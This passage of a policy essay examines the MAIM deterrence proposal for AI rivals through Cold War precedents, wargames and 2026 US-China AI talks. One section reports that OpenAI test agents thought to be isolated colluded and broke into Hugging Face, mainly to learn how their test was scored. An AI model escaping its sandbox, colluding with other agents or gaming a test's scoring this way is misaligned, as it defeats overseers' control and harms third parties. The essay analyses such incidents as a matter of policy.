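If one nuclear power attacked another's AI project, both governments would have to keep the conflict small. Hendrycks and colleagues take two ideas for this from the Cold War. AI rivals would leave their projects open to attack, much as the superpowers left their cities open to each other's missiles. They would also explain in advance which hostile steps they might take, and in what order.

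### Why missile defence looked dangerous

A missile defence is much more useful to a country that strikes first than to the country it strikes. Take the earlier example of a country with 1,000 one-megaton warheads, and suppose its enemy has 350 interceptors that each destroy one warhead. If the country launches everything, 650 warheads get through, far more than the 400 that McNamara's analysts considered enough. If the enemy strikes first and destroys 600 warheads on the ground, the country has 400 left to fire back, and only 50 get through.

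Fifty such warheads would still kill millions of people, so the enemy's leaders might not be tempted to strike first. But the country cannot count on that, so it has a reason to launch early in a crisis and to build more weapons. To land 400 warheads despite 350 interceptors and a surprise attack that destroys 60 percent of its arsenal, it would need 1,875 warheads, 875 more than it has.

McNamara made this case to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. The Soviet Union was then building interceptors around Moscow, and Kosygin replied angrily that defence was moral and offence immoral. His government changed its position within five years, perhaps partly because the United States had begun building its own defence.

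### The ABM Treaty and its end

President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in Moscow in May 1972. It let each country defend its capital and one field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut the two areas to one. The Soviet Union kept its interceptors around Moscow. The United States chose a missile field in North Dakota, then shut the site down in 1976, a few months after finishing it. The treaty also banned testing interceptors based at sea, in the air or in space. New early-warning radars had to be built along the edge of a country's territory and face outwards, because a large radar in the interior could help guide interceptors.

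These rules were fairly easy to check. In 1983 American satellites photographed a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. Soviet officials denied for years that it broke the treaty, but admitted in 1989 that it did and agreed to take it down.

In March 1983 President Reagan asked American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), studied lasers and interceptors in orbit. Reagan conceded in the same speech that defences combined with offensive weapons could look aggressive, and within days the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov accused him of trying to disarm the Soviet Union. Reagan later offered to share the technology, but Mikhail Gorbachev did not believe him, pointing out that the Americans would not even share equipment for dairies. At Reykjavik in October 1986 they discussed abolishing their nuclear weapons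 altogether, but the talks collapsed because Gorbachev wanted SDI research confined to the laboratory for ten years. SDI blocked an agreement even though no shield had been built and many physicists thought none could be. By 1993 the United States had spent about $30 billion on the programme and deployed none of it.

In December 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and it ended the following June. Bush wanted to stop the few missiles that terrorists or a hostile small state might fire, and did not claim to need protection from Russia. But the treaty's limits, which kept the United States vulnerable to Russia, also stood in the way of the defence he wanted. The United States went on to deploy 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, far too few to blunt a Russian retaliation. President Putin called the withdrawal a mistake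 but said it did not threaten Russia's security. In 2018, however, he presented several new nuclear weapons designed to get around missile defences and blamed the American withdrawal for them.

### An understanding not to fortify

Hendrycks and colleagues cite the ABM Treaty as a precedent and suggest that AI powers could reach a similar understanding not to fortify their data centres. Without one, a developer might move its chips into a mountain, and its rivals would have to attack before the builders finished, use much heavier weapons later, or give up the threat of attack.

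Such an understanding might work for buildings, because excavation takes years and satellites can photograph it, as they photographed the radar at Krasnoyarsk. It is less likely to work for software, because a company can install stronger encryption, check its employees more carefully and keep better backups without changing anything a satellite could see.

The superpowers also owned the missiles and radars that their treaty limited, whereas private companies own most AI data centres. They protect them for ordinary business reasons, and some now have military reasons too. After the Iranian drone strikes of 2026, the United Arab Emirates considered spreading a planned AI campus across the country and putting data centres underground. These measures were a response to the threat from Iran, but they would also protect a project from China or the United States. An understanding between the big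 powers would have to either forbid such measures or allow a growing exception for them, which is roughly the choice Bush faced in 2001.

American defence analysts, too, are recommending more protection. *Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, recommends that the government protect the commercial software, cloud providers and AI systems that support military mobilisation, as well as the buildings. Its list includes backups that nobody can alter, tested ways of rolling a model back to an earlier version, tight limits on what AI agents may do, and manual procedures for when the computers fail. These precautions are sensible for an army that relies on AI, but they are also close to an ideal defence against covert sabotage of a training run, and a company that installed them for the army would probably also use them in its research. Frelinger and Mueller want the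 United States to make its whole AI industry more resilient, so the advice to stay vulnerable has little support among people who plan for war.

A state might even provoke an attack by starting to fortify. Cold War planners worried that evacuating a city in a crisis would look like preparation for a first strike. A company that suddenly moved its best chips underground could give the same impression, and its rivals would know they had less chance of stopping it each week.

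### Thieves and saboteurs

Leaving AI projects vulnerable to sabotage by rival states also conflicts with another part of the strategy. Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep advanced models away from terrorists, and the security needed for that would also make sabotage harder.

A government can most easily protect its models from theft while leaving its data centres open to sabotage when the saboteur would use missiles. Guards, fences and encryption help against thieves but don't stop a cruise missile. The government could therefore secure the models against theft as well as it liked and still leave the data centre above ground, with one power supply and no air defences.

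Online, defenses against theft and sabotage are only partly separate. A thief has to copy a very large file out of the company's network, while a saboteur may only need to make a small change inside it, so a company could hinder the thief more by slowing all large outgoing transfers. But both would probably begin with a stolen password, a compromised supplier or a bribed employee, and a company that closed those routes to thieves would also close them to saboteurs.

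Security that keeps criminals from stealing a model could also keep out a rival state trying to sabotage it, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose ten criminal groups each try to steal a model once a month, and the company stops 99 percent of the attempts. With 120 attempts a year, it has a 70 percent chance of losing the model within the year. To lower that chance to 1 percent, it has to stop all but about one attempt in 12,000. If a rival state also tried once a month, and each attempt was 100 times as likely to succeed as a criminal group's, it would have about a 10 percent chance of getting in during the year. That is far below the earlier example, where sabotage had to look about 91 percent certain to succeed before it would deter anyone.

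The numbers are invented, and a great power's hackers may be much more than 100 times as likely to succeed as a criminal gang. But the gap will probably narrow. If AI lets amateurs attack like professionals, a company will need defences good enough to stop today's professionals just to keep amateurs out.

If security is good enough to shut out foreign hackers, missiles become the only threat left. The escalation ladder would then lose the lower steps that were supposed to give a developer time to reconsider, and a state that wanted to stop a recursion would have to begin with an act of war. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists preventive war among the catastrophic risks of an AGI race and treats it as particularly plausible when a state cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate its adversaries. The paper also suggests that "carefully crafted deterrence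 measures" might form part of an alternative to racing, but a deterrent made only of missiles would be crude.

A state can protect its models from theft while leaving its buildings exposed to bombing. But the better it protects the models, the more violent its rivals' remaining options for stopping the project become.

### Building away from cities

Hendrycks and colleagues also advise states to put data centres that might become targets far from large populations. They compare this with city avoidance, the Cold War idea of aiming at military targets and sparing civilians. McNamara proposed a version of it in a June 1962 speech. Critics objected that a plan to destroy an enemy's missiles makes most sense for a country that means to strike first, since the silos will be empty once the enemy has launched. McNamara soon moved towards the standard of assured destruction.

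Building AI data centres away from cities would make a strike on one less likely to lead to war, because it would kill fewer people and put the victim's government under less pressure to escalate. Training a model doesn't require customers nearby, so developers can build wherever they find land and electricity. But they have not always chosen remote sites. xAI built its Colossus data centre in Memphis, a city of about 600,000 people. The world's largest cluster of data centres is in the Virginia suburbs of Washington, where a missile aimed at a data centre could be mistaken for an attack on the Pentagon.

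A president who would never bomb a building in a suburb might agree to bomb one in a desert. Remote siting therefore makes the threat of attack more believable, as MAIM's proponents would want, but it also makes an attack more likely if the threat fails to deter. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends mostly on how well the two governments could contain the conflict that followed.

### A published ladder

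The best-known escalation ladder, drawn up by the strategist Herman Kahn in 1965, had 44 rungs, from a minor crisis to all-out nuclear war. Kahn meant it as a tool for analysts, and no Soviet leader had agreed to it. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI powers to go further and explain their own ladders to one another. A victim that recognises an attack as a known step with a limited purpose is less likely to mistake it for the start of a war.

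Suppose China had told the United States that it would respond to a recursion first by disrupting the training run, then by launching an open cyberattack on the company, and by firing missiles only if both failed. An American president who learned that someone had corrupted a training run would have some reason to think no missiles were coming yet, and would know what the company had to stop doing.

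A published escalation ladder reassures a rival only if the rival believes it, and a state planning a surprise missile strike would publish an equally reassuring one. The state that published it would also have to escalate one step at a time, and a short period of recursive AI improvement might not leave time for that.

The covert attacks that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend create a different problem, because the victim may not notice them. If it misses the first two steps, the third will seem to come without warning, even though the saboteur may believe it has already given two warnings.

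A victim that finds an intruder may still misjudge what the intruder intends. In February 2024, American agencies said that Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers, had broken into the networks of energy, water and transport companies. The agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt those services in a crisis. Someone who finds similar access inside an AI company cannot easily tell whether the hackers mean to read research notes, spoil one experiment or shut down the whole site when a war starts.

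### The threat that leaves something to chance

Even if both sides understood the ladder, neither could be certain of stopping halfway up. The economist Thomas Schelling thought this uncertainty could be useful. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he asked how a country could threaten nuclear war when carrying out the threat would be suicide. His answer was "the threat that leaves something to chance". The country can take a step that raises the risk of a war neither side wants, without promising to start one on purpose, and leave its opponent to decide whether to let that risk grow. Schelling pictured the brink as a curved slope that gets steeper, where a person can slip without deciding to jump.

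MAIM depends on the risk of uncontrolled escalation more than its proponents usually admit. According to IAPS, the claim that MAIM already exists assumes, among other things, that the United States will back down rather than risk a third world war. China could hardly convince anyone that it would start such a war over a data centre. It could more plausibly start a sabotage campaign that might get out of hand.

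Suppose each attack carries a 2 percent chance of leading to general war. Five attacks would then carry a risk of about 10 percent, and the 20 attacks in the earlier example of a ten-year campaign would carry a risk of about 33 percent. If the United States values superintelligence at 100 and general war at minus 10,000, its expected loss from war alone is 200 for a single attack. It would do better to give up the project, even if the project were certain to succeed. China runs the same risk, so it would attack only if stopping the project were worth more than 200 to it.

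Suppose that a clear escalation ladder that both sides understand well cuts the risk of war to 0.2 percent per attack. The expected loss falls to 20, and the United States would rather accept that loss and continue. By making the conflict safer, the two governments would have removed much of the reason to stop.

Glenn Snyder, whose distinction between denial and punishment underlies this debate, noticed a similar problem in 1965. If each superpower felt sure that neither would start a nuclear war, both might feel freer to fight smaller ones. Later writers called this the stability-instability paradox. For MAIM, it means that an escalation ladder that makes war less likely also weakens the threat of war. Sabotage that reliably stopped a project would not need that threat, but most of the evidence suggests that sabotage only delays projects, so a state that relies on it needs its rival to fear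 something worse.

### Not knowing who attacked

An escalation ladder helps only if the victim knows who is attacking. AI companies have many enemies, including criminals, angry former employees and several foreign intelligence services, and a skilled attacker can leave false clues. Russian military hackers who disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea had planted code that pointed to North Korea. Russia could similarly sabotage an American AI project and leave traces pointing to China, which would slow the leader in AI and set Russia's two strongest competitors against each other.

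Doubt about who is responsible for an attack can also slow escalation. In a tabletop exercise reported in The Republic of Agora (2025), players responding to attacks in scenarios involving China and Russia held back from quick retaliation for this reason. One player described having to "hurry up and wait", acting forcefully enough to look serious while buying time to identify the attacker.

Such restraint has a Cold War precedent. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly flew fighters against the Americans. American officials knew but kept quiet, since publicity would have brought demands to widen the war. A government whose AI company was sabotaged might likewise prefer to describe the sabotage as a technical fault. Covert attacks are therefore probably safer than open ones, at least at first, although they make it less clear what the victim must do to stop them.

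The delay is useful only if it leads to the right answer. In seven games from RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, played between June 2025 and April 2026, China stirred up American anger about AI and job losses, then physically attacked AI infrastructure. Protest, foreign influence, hacking and physical attacks were hard to tell apart, and the players had trouble deciding in time who was responsible or how to respond. A fire at a data centre might be arson by an unemployed local, sabotage by a foreign agent, or arson by a local whom a foreign agent had encouraged, and each calls for a different response.

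### Acting before it is too late

A government will find it much harder to wait for better evidence if it thinks its chance to act is disappearing. In Schelling's example of a similar trap, a householder comes downstairs at night with a gun and finds an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each may shoot because he expects the other to.

*Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes another RAND exercise, *Cyber Surprise*, that put players in this position. In six sessions in 2025, they acted as the American president's senior advisers. They learned that China had a new AI system, LING MAO, that could find and repair weaknesses in software. American spies then began to lose access to Chinese networks they had been inside for years. Cyberattacks on American banks, factories and telephone companies followed. The evidence suggested that China was responsible but did not prove it.

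Many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or to use their remaining access before it vanished. Several described their position as "use it or lose it". They had little reliable intelligence on what LING MAO could do, or even on how far American systems had come. China first alarmed them by repairing its own computers, which was a defensive measure. This is a serious difficulty for any plan that combines a threat of sabotage with better security, because when one side sets out to repair a weakness, the other may decide to exploit it first.

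RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* reaches a related result with a mathematical model. As AGI seems to get closer, rivals have less time to punish anyone who breaks an agreement to hold back, so threats of later punishment deter less. The same applies to an escalation ladder whose heavier steps come last. A developer that expects to finish in three months has little to fear from a step its rival won't take until the fourth month, and a rival that knows this has a reason to skip the earlier steps.

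RAND researchers have also built a game, Breakwater, to study how attacks on AI projects might begin. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes a race in which either side may attack parts of the other's AI industry to secure a lead or to keep the other from reaching AGI first. The attacks can involve military force, cyberwarfare or other means outside normal peacetime politics. The game is designed to explore when competitors would resort to such attacks, how beliefs about the speed of AI progress affect the risks players will take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. RAND classes the results of the early plays as initial observations and hypotheses. They can guide the design of later games but cannot be used to estimate how often a real race would end in an attack.

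The *Cyber Surprise* results should also be treated with caution. The six groups of advisers played for an afternoon and did not have to face voters, allies or their own deaths, which may have made them bolder. Kennedy's and Johnson's real advisers had far longer to decide what to do about China's nuclear plants, and they chose to wait.

### Too close to nuclear weapons

The most dangerous mistake would be to interpret an attack on an AI project as an attack on nuclear forces. This could happen in several ways, some of which follow from decisions governments have already made.

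The armed forces increasingly use the same companies and computers as everyone else. In December 2022 the Pentagon gave Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle shares in a cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion. A Chinese hacker who meant to disable one company's AI research might therefore also disrupt military systems. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the British Foreign Office, notes that researchers have paid little attention to how disrupting AI systems could threaten strategic stability. It predicts that the consequences of interference will grow as governments rely more on AI to make decisions. A general who lost his AI systems during a crisis would find it hard to assume that the attacker only meant to delay a commercial training run.

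Missile strikes are riskier because they could be mistaken for a nuclear attack. To hit most American data centres from its own territory, China would need intercontinental missiles, and those it is known to have carry nuclear warheads. American officers would detect a launch and have about half an hour to decide what it was. China could make the same mistake if the United States sent in stealth bombers, which can carry conventional or nuclear bombs. The bombers might also have to destroy radars on the way that China uses to warn of a nuclear attack.

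An escalation ladder that two governments have discussed at a summit might not prevent war if the officers watching for attacks have never heard of it. In January 1995, Norwegian scientists notified Russia before launching a rocket to study the northern lights, but the message never reached the Russian radar crews, who thought the rocket might be an American missile launched from a submarine. President Yeltsin opened the briefcase from which he could order a nuclear strike before the crews saw that the rocket was heading out to sea.

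Building data centres away from cities can make this worse too, because countries have also put their missiles in remote areas. The data centres would have to be far from missiles as well. Microsoft runs data centres in Cheyenne, Wyoming, where an air force base controls 150 nuclear missiles in the surrounding plains. China's plan to move computing to the west of the country, announced in 2022, includes centres in Inner Mongolia and Gansu. China has built fields of missile silos in the same two regions, although a silo may be hundreds of kilometres from the nearest computing centre.

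### Accidents that look like attacks

In a large attack in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other AI developers. Everything so far assumes that a government or a criminal is behind an attack, but neither was behind this one. CSIS discusses the attack alongside the cyber rivalry between the United States and China.

METR published its investigation of the case in August 2026. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI believed it had isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the main motive was to find out how the test's scoring worked. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were the likely source.

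We can only infer how such an accident might lead to a confrontation between states, because in this case the victim was a private company and OpenAI traced the attack to itself. If the agents had instead looked for their answers in the computers of a Chinese AI company or government ministry, Chinese investigators would have seen hundreds of coordinated intruders arriving from an American AI company's systems and searching through sensitive files. On the ladder that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, that would look like espionage or the start of sabotage.

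MAIM would make a country more likely to mistake an accident for sabotage. Suppose China expects four accidents a year and one act of American sabotage that leaves the same traces. Any single incident then has a 20 percent chance of being sabotage. If the two countries adopt MAIM and the United States carries out six acts of sabotage a year, the chance rises to 60 percent, although accidents are as common as before. Making each side's readiness to sabotage common knowledge is supposed to prevent misunderstanding, but here it would make sabotage the natural explanation even for an accident.

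China would have little reason to believe an American denial, since a guilty government would also deny responsibility. The best evidence of innocence would be the agents' messages, which METR used to reconstruct what had happened. But to convince China, the United States would have to let Chinese experts, or outsiders whom China trusted, see some of its leading AI company's records within days. OpenAI needed a week after the attack ended to identify its own agents, and METR's report came out more than a month later.

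In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) give some idea of what a government might do in the meantime. They ran a two-hour exercise four times with different players, who advised the president on a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. About a week later in the game, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it. Before that, they had favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or somebody else. Retaliating against China would do nothing to stop a runaway AI, and might deprive the United States of the help it needed to shut one down.

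Accidents also give saboteurs an excuse. Since July 2026, a state whose hackers are caught inside a rival's AI company can plausibly blame a test that went wrong. The victim may suspect a lie and accept the story anyway, because it lets both governments avoid a fight. That would keep the peace for a while, but the saboteur would also learn that it could try again.

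## Moving from threats to an agreement

Hendrycks and colleagues write that the standoff is "not meant to persist for decades". They end their paper by sketching how rivals could move from it to a cautious, jointly supervised attempt to build superintelligence.

### How the standoff could end

As long as every state fears sabotage, a government that wants more capable AI has to convince its rivals that its projects are harmless. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this to push governments towards transparency. States would add verification, and later jointly controlled off-switches, to their spying and sabotage. As AI made them all richer, they would see more to gain from trade, and relations would improve. An intelligence recursion could then go ahead slowly under the supervision of several governments, with a low tolerance for risk and a negotiated division of the benefits.

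The paper gives this last stage a single sentence. Elsewhere it says that proper human inspection would slow a recursion greatly, and that one measure of caution is the share of computing power spent on improving safeguards. It does not specify who would run the project, who would hold the finished AI or which governments could halt the work. Hendrycks and colleagues class the Baruch Plan, a 1946 proposal for international ownership of dangerous nuclear facilities, as a "high control" policy. They prefer a middle course modelled on bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency. But a recursion that several governments supervise and share is closer to the Baruch Plan than to an inspection agency.

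A slow project is also easy to overtake. Suppose the supervised recursion doubles the old pace of research, while a secret one runs at ten times the old pace but starts two years behind, measured at that old pace. The secret project gains eight years of progress every year, so it catches up in three months. In the earlier example, other states needed five months to detect and stop a forbidden project. A secret project would probably have fewer chips and run more slowly than this, but the agreement would still need better detection than the standoff did.

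Alexandr Wang, one of the paper's three authors and now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on 22 November 2026. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him as finding it "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" alongside superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people in every field. A joint project would ease the fear that one country will dominate the rest, but it would not by itself make the AI easier to control.

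### A switch that both sides hold

Hendrycks and colleagues do not describe how a joint off-switch would work. One possibility is a chip that runs only while it holds a current licence, which both governments have to renew. If China suspected that an American project had crossed the line, it could refuse to renew. With weekly licences, the chips would all stop within seven days and stay off until the two governments settled the dispute. This would be denial without an attack, and it could last much longer than the damage from most sabotage.

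The governments would have to decide who may use the switch. If both must agree to stop the chips, the one breaking the agreement can refuse. If either can stop them alone, it can also shut down the other's AI industry during a quarrel over tariffs or Taiwan. If each government has a 5 percent chance of doing this in any given year, the chance that at least one does it within ten years is about 64 percent. They could reduce the harm by putting the switch only in chips registered for frontier research, but then a government that wanted to cheat would use other chips.

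Governments and companies have objected to much less than such an agreement would require. In July 2025, after American lawmakers had proposed tracking the location of chips, China's internet regulator summoned the chipmaker Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in a chip it sold in China. Nvidia replied that its chips had no kill switches and should not have them, because hackers could exploit them too.

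### Three other plans

MIRI wants an agreement before anyone gets close to superintelligence. Michael Mazarr of RAND wants rivals to promise not to attack each other's projects. His RAND colleagues David Frelinger and Karl Mueller want the United States to be able to survive a rival's lead.

| | What states would have to do | Where force remains | What would make it fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIM's planned ending | Accept inspections, shared off-switches and a jointly supervised recursion | Sabotage of projects outside the agreement | A fast secret project, or loss of control of the supervised one |
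| MIRI's agreement | Stop training the largest models and let inspectors monitor most AI chips | Sabotage or military attack as a last resort | Hidden chips, better algorithms or a major power that refuses to join |
| Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium | Promise restraint, keep pace in AI and prepare society for attacks and accidents | Retaliation against an attacker | A sudden lead that lets one country dominate |
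| AGI Rideout | Protect the AI industry and prepare for a rival's new weapons | Defence against those weapons | A lead that no defence can survive |

MIRI published a draft agreement in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of what outsiders think GPT-4 needed. The coalition would also monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022. Running at 40 percent of their top speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the limit, so leaving smaller groups unmonitored is fairly safe. But 1,000 hidden H100s would reach it in about a month and would fit in an ordinary commercial building.

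The draft also bans research that makes AI training much more efficient, because better algorithms would weaken the limit. States would have to commit to far more than under MAIM. They would give up most further progress in AI, including its military uses, and police what scientists may study. MIRI acknowledges that the political will for this does not yet exist. President Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, though VOA also quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, calling for a ban.

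As a last resort, MIRI's draft lets members use cyberattacks or military force against a country that is about to build superintelligence, even one that never joined. To a nonmember, the agreement would look much like MAIM with a clearer red line, and a nuclear-armed nonmember could still retaliate. But an attack might achieve more than under MAIM, because the members would control the supply of chips. A project that lost 90 percent of its chips and could not replace them for five years would lose four and a half years, compared with 5.4 months in the earlier example.

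Mazarr thinks there will be no single moment when a country has to attack or submit. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields. He also expects many discoveries to take years to become products or weapons. He therefore worries more about a growing series of accidents and attacks, such as a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen, than about one country disarming the rest.

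Under Mazarr's proposal, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. The United States would also watch foreign AI programmes closely and invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind. Above all, it would prepare its infrastructure, companies and citizens to withstand disruption. Mazarr concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough. The Soviet Union promised in 1982 never to use nuclear weapons first, but NATO did not rely on the promise, and Russia dropped it in 1993.

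Mazarr's plan keeps force in the background as a threat of punishment, since he wants an attacker to expect retaliation. He would also hide, disperse and defend AI sites, a form of denial aimed at saboteurs. But his plan has no way to stop a rival from building superintelligence. If progress turned out to be sudden after all, both countries might have spent years protecting their AI industries, leaving each with little ability to sabotage the other. Preparing for accidents would also help little if a recursion escaped control altogether.

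Frelinger and Mueller attribute the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that whoever reaches AGI first will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Under their AGI Rideout strategy, the United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter the military capabilities that a rival's AI might rapidly produce, rather than try to win the race or slow it. In nuclear planning, riding out an attack means absorbing it before responding, which works only if enough of a country's forces survive.

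This strategy also fits Snyder's definition of denial, because it would take away what the rival hoped to gain. MAIM lowers the chance that a project succeeds, while AGI Rideout lowers the value of success. In the earlier calculation, cutting the gain from 1,000 to 100 raised the minimum chance of success needed to justify trying from 1 percent to about 9 percent. The defender would not have to attack anyone in peacetime, but it would have to prepare for weapons that nobody has invented and convince its rival that the preparations would work.

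A country may be able to survive its rival's lead for another reason. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that accidents and misuse will reduce the benefits of advanced AI, so a country that arrives later but handles the risks better could pull ahead. Suppose advanced AI is worth 100 a year to each of two countries. The first loses 40 of that to accidents. The second starts a year later and loses only 10. Three years after the first country started, both have gained 180, and the second then moves ahead. Jackson applies this argument to futures between great abundance and catastrophe. A country with a strategic monopoly, however, could prevent its rival from catching up.

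### What it took in the Cold War

The first plan for international nuclear control dates from March 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. An American committee proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and run the dangerous plants. The authority would spread the plants among several countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, other governments would have warning and time to respond.

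The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations that June. He added swift punishment for violators, which no country could veto. The United States would give up its own bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not give up its veto. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never adopted. Soviet scientists had started their first nuclear reactor a few days before the vote.

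The American nuclear monopoly gave Stalin a reason to get his own bomb rather than accept international control of atomic weapons, and the United States could not be sure of stopping him. An agreement to let AI improve itself under international supervision would raise the same question of who gives up an advantage first. A country that is ahead in AI will want inspections before it shares anything, while its rival will want a share before it lets inspectors see how far behind it is.

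The superpowers had more success after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. During the crisis, the Americans needed about 12 hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's messages. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, known as the hotline. They used it in the 1967 Middle East war, when President Johnson told Moscow that American aircraft were flying out to investigate an attack on the USS *Liberty*, not to join the fighting. In 1971 they also promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion.

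China's first nuclear test in 1964 made both superpowers more worried about the spread of the bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in 1970. Members without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and the nuclear powers' promise to negotiate disarmament. In 1963 Kennedy had feared that as many as 25 countries might have the bomb during the 1970s, but only nine have it today. In the 1970s the United States also pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which relied on it for protection, to stop their weapons work. It had no such leverage over the Soviet Union and has none over China.

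The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969. At the time of the Cuban crisis the Soviet Union had only a few dozen intercontinental missiles, but by 1970 it had more than the Americans' 1,054. Each side could count the other's launchers by satellite. In May 1972, alongside the treaty on missile defences, the two countries signed an interim agreement that froze the number of missile launchers. It did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry, and both sides added thousands of warheads.

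### Deterrence, crisis or parity

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the need to maintain deterrence would give governments a reason to accept verification. The Cold War partly supports this. Neither superpower could expect to win a nuclear war, so both could gain from rules. But nuclear deterrence existed for years before most arms control agreements, and events determined when they came. The hotline followed the Cuban Missile Crisis, the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed China's first nuclear test, and SALT followed Soviet gains that brought rough parity.

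Each superpower could sign SALT knowing that a few dozen hidden missiles on the other side would not leave it defenceless. If superintelligence gave its owner a decisive advantage, a single hidden project might leave a rival defenceless, so AI rivals would need much stricter verification before they could sign a similar agreement.

Iran is a better precedent for Hendrycks and Khoja. It accepted limits and inspections in 2015 after years of sanctions, sabotage and Israeli threats to bomb its nuclear sites. But Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, and the sanctions probably mattered at least as much as the threats.

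A bargaining example shows why parity makes agreement easier. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to whoever builds it first and nothing to the other side, and the dangers of racing reduce each side's payoff by 10. A leader with a 70 percent chance of winning expects 60 from the race, and its rival expects 20. If they cooperated, they would avoid the danger and have the full 100 to divide, but the leader would reject an equal split of 50 each. If their chances were even, each would expect 40 from racing, and both would prefer the equal split.

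Sabotage could bring the leader and its rival closer to parity. If the leader believed sabotage could cut its chance of winning from 70 to 55 percent, racing would be worth 45 to it, and it would accept half. A threat of sabotage might therefore help produce an agreement even if sabotage could not prevent superintelligence. This is probably the best case for MAIM as a route to negotiation, but it assumes the winner would later hand over the promised share, and nobody could easily force a country with superintelligence to do so.

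### Washington and Beijing in 2026

American and Chinese officials discussed the risks of AI in Geneva in May 2024 without reaching an agreement. They returned to the subject in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that this was the first AI dialogue under their trade consultations. Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the dialogue.

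President Xi visited Washington later that month. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the two governments agreed to create a channel for AI-related incidents, hold another AI dialogue in November and sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The announcement came about ten weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but the timing is only weak evidence that crises produce agreements. Neither government had publicly threatened to attack the other's AI projects, so there is no sign that deterrence by denial produced the channel.

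The White House gave no opening date for the channel. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the governments had not settled which incidents would justify using it or what information they would share. The 1971 nuclear agreement was clearer about which incidents qualified. A channel also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

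After the September summit, Trump claimed that the United States was ahead in AI "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half" and said he was "not looking to open it up". Believing this gives him the same reason to refuse equal terms as the leader in the bargaining example. He may be overestimating the lead, but his belief is enough to make inspections unlikely.

Bessent was more encouraging about limited cooperation. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes a speech in which he said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such exchanges could help developers catch dangerous behaviour without either government having to reveal how its best models work.

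Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The agreement sounds broader than President Biden and Xi's November 2024 understanding, which covered decisions to use nuclear weapons. But it would not restrict a recursion inside a company's data centre, or stop a general from ordering an attack on a data centre.

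The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account of the summit promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says the leaders discussed superintelligence without going into how to define it. Any red line would need a definition. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

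The two governments scheduled the next round of AI talks for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from 聯合新聞網. Trump and Xi planned to meet in Miami in mid-December. Officials could make the incident channel more useful, without limiting anyone's research, by agreeing on what each side must report and how soon. If an attack like the one on Hugging Face hit a Chinese ministry, a rule that required warnings only after the cause was certain could leave China without an explanation for a week or more. The governments would do better to report a suspected accident at once and correct the details later.
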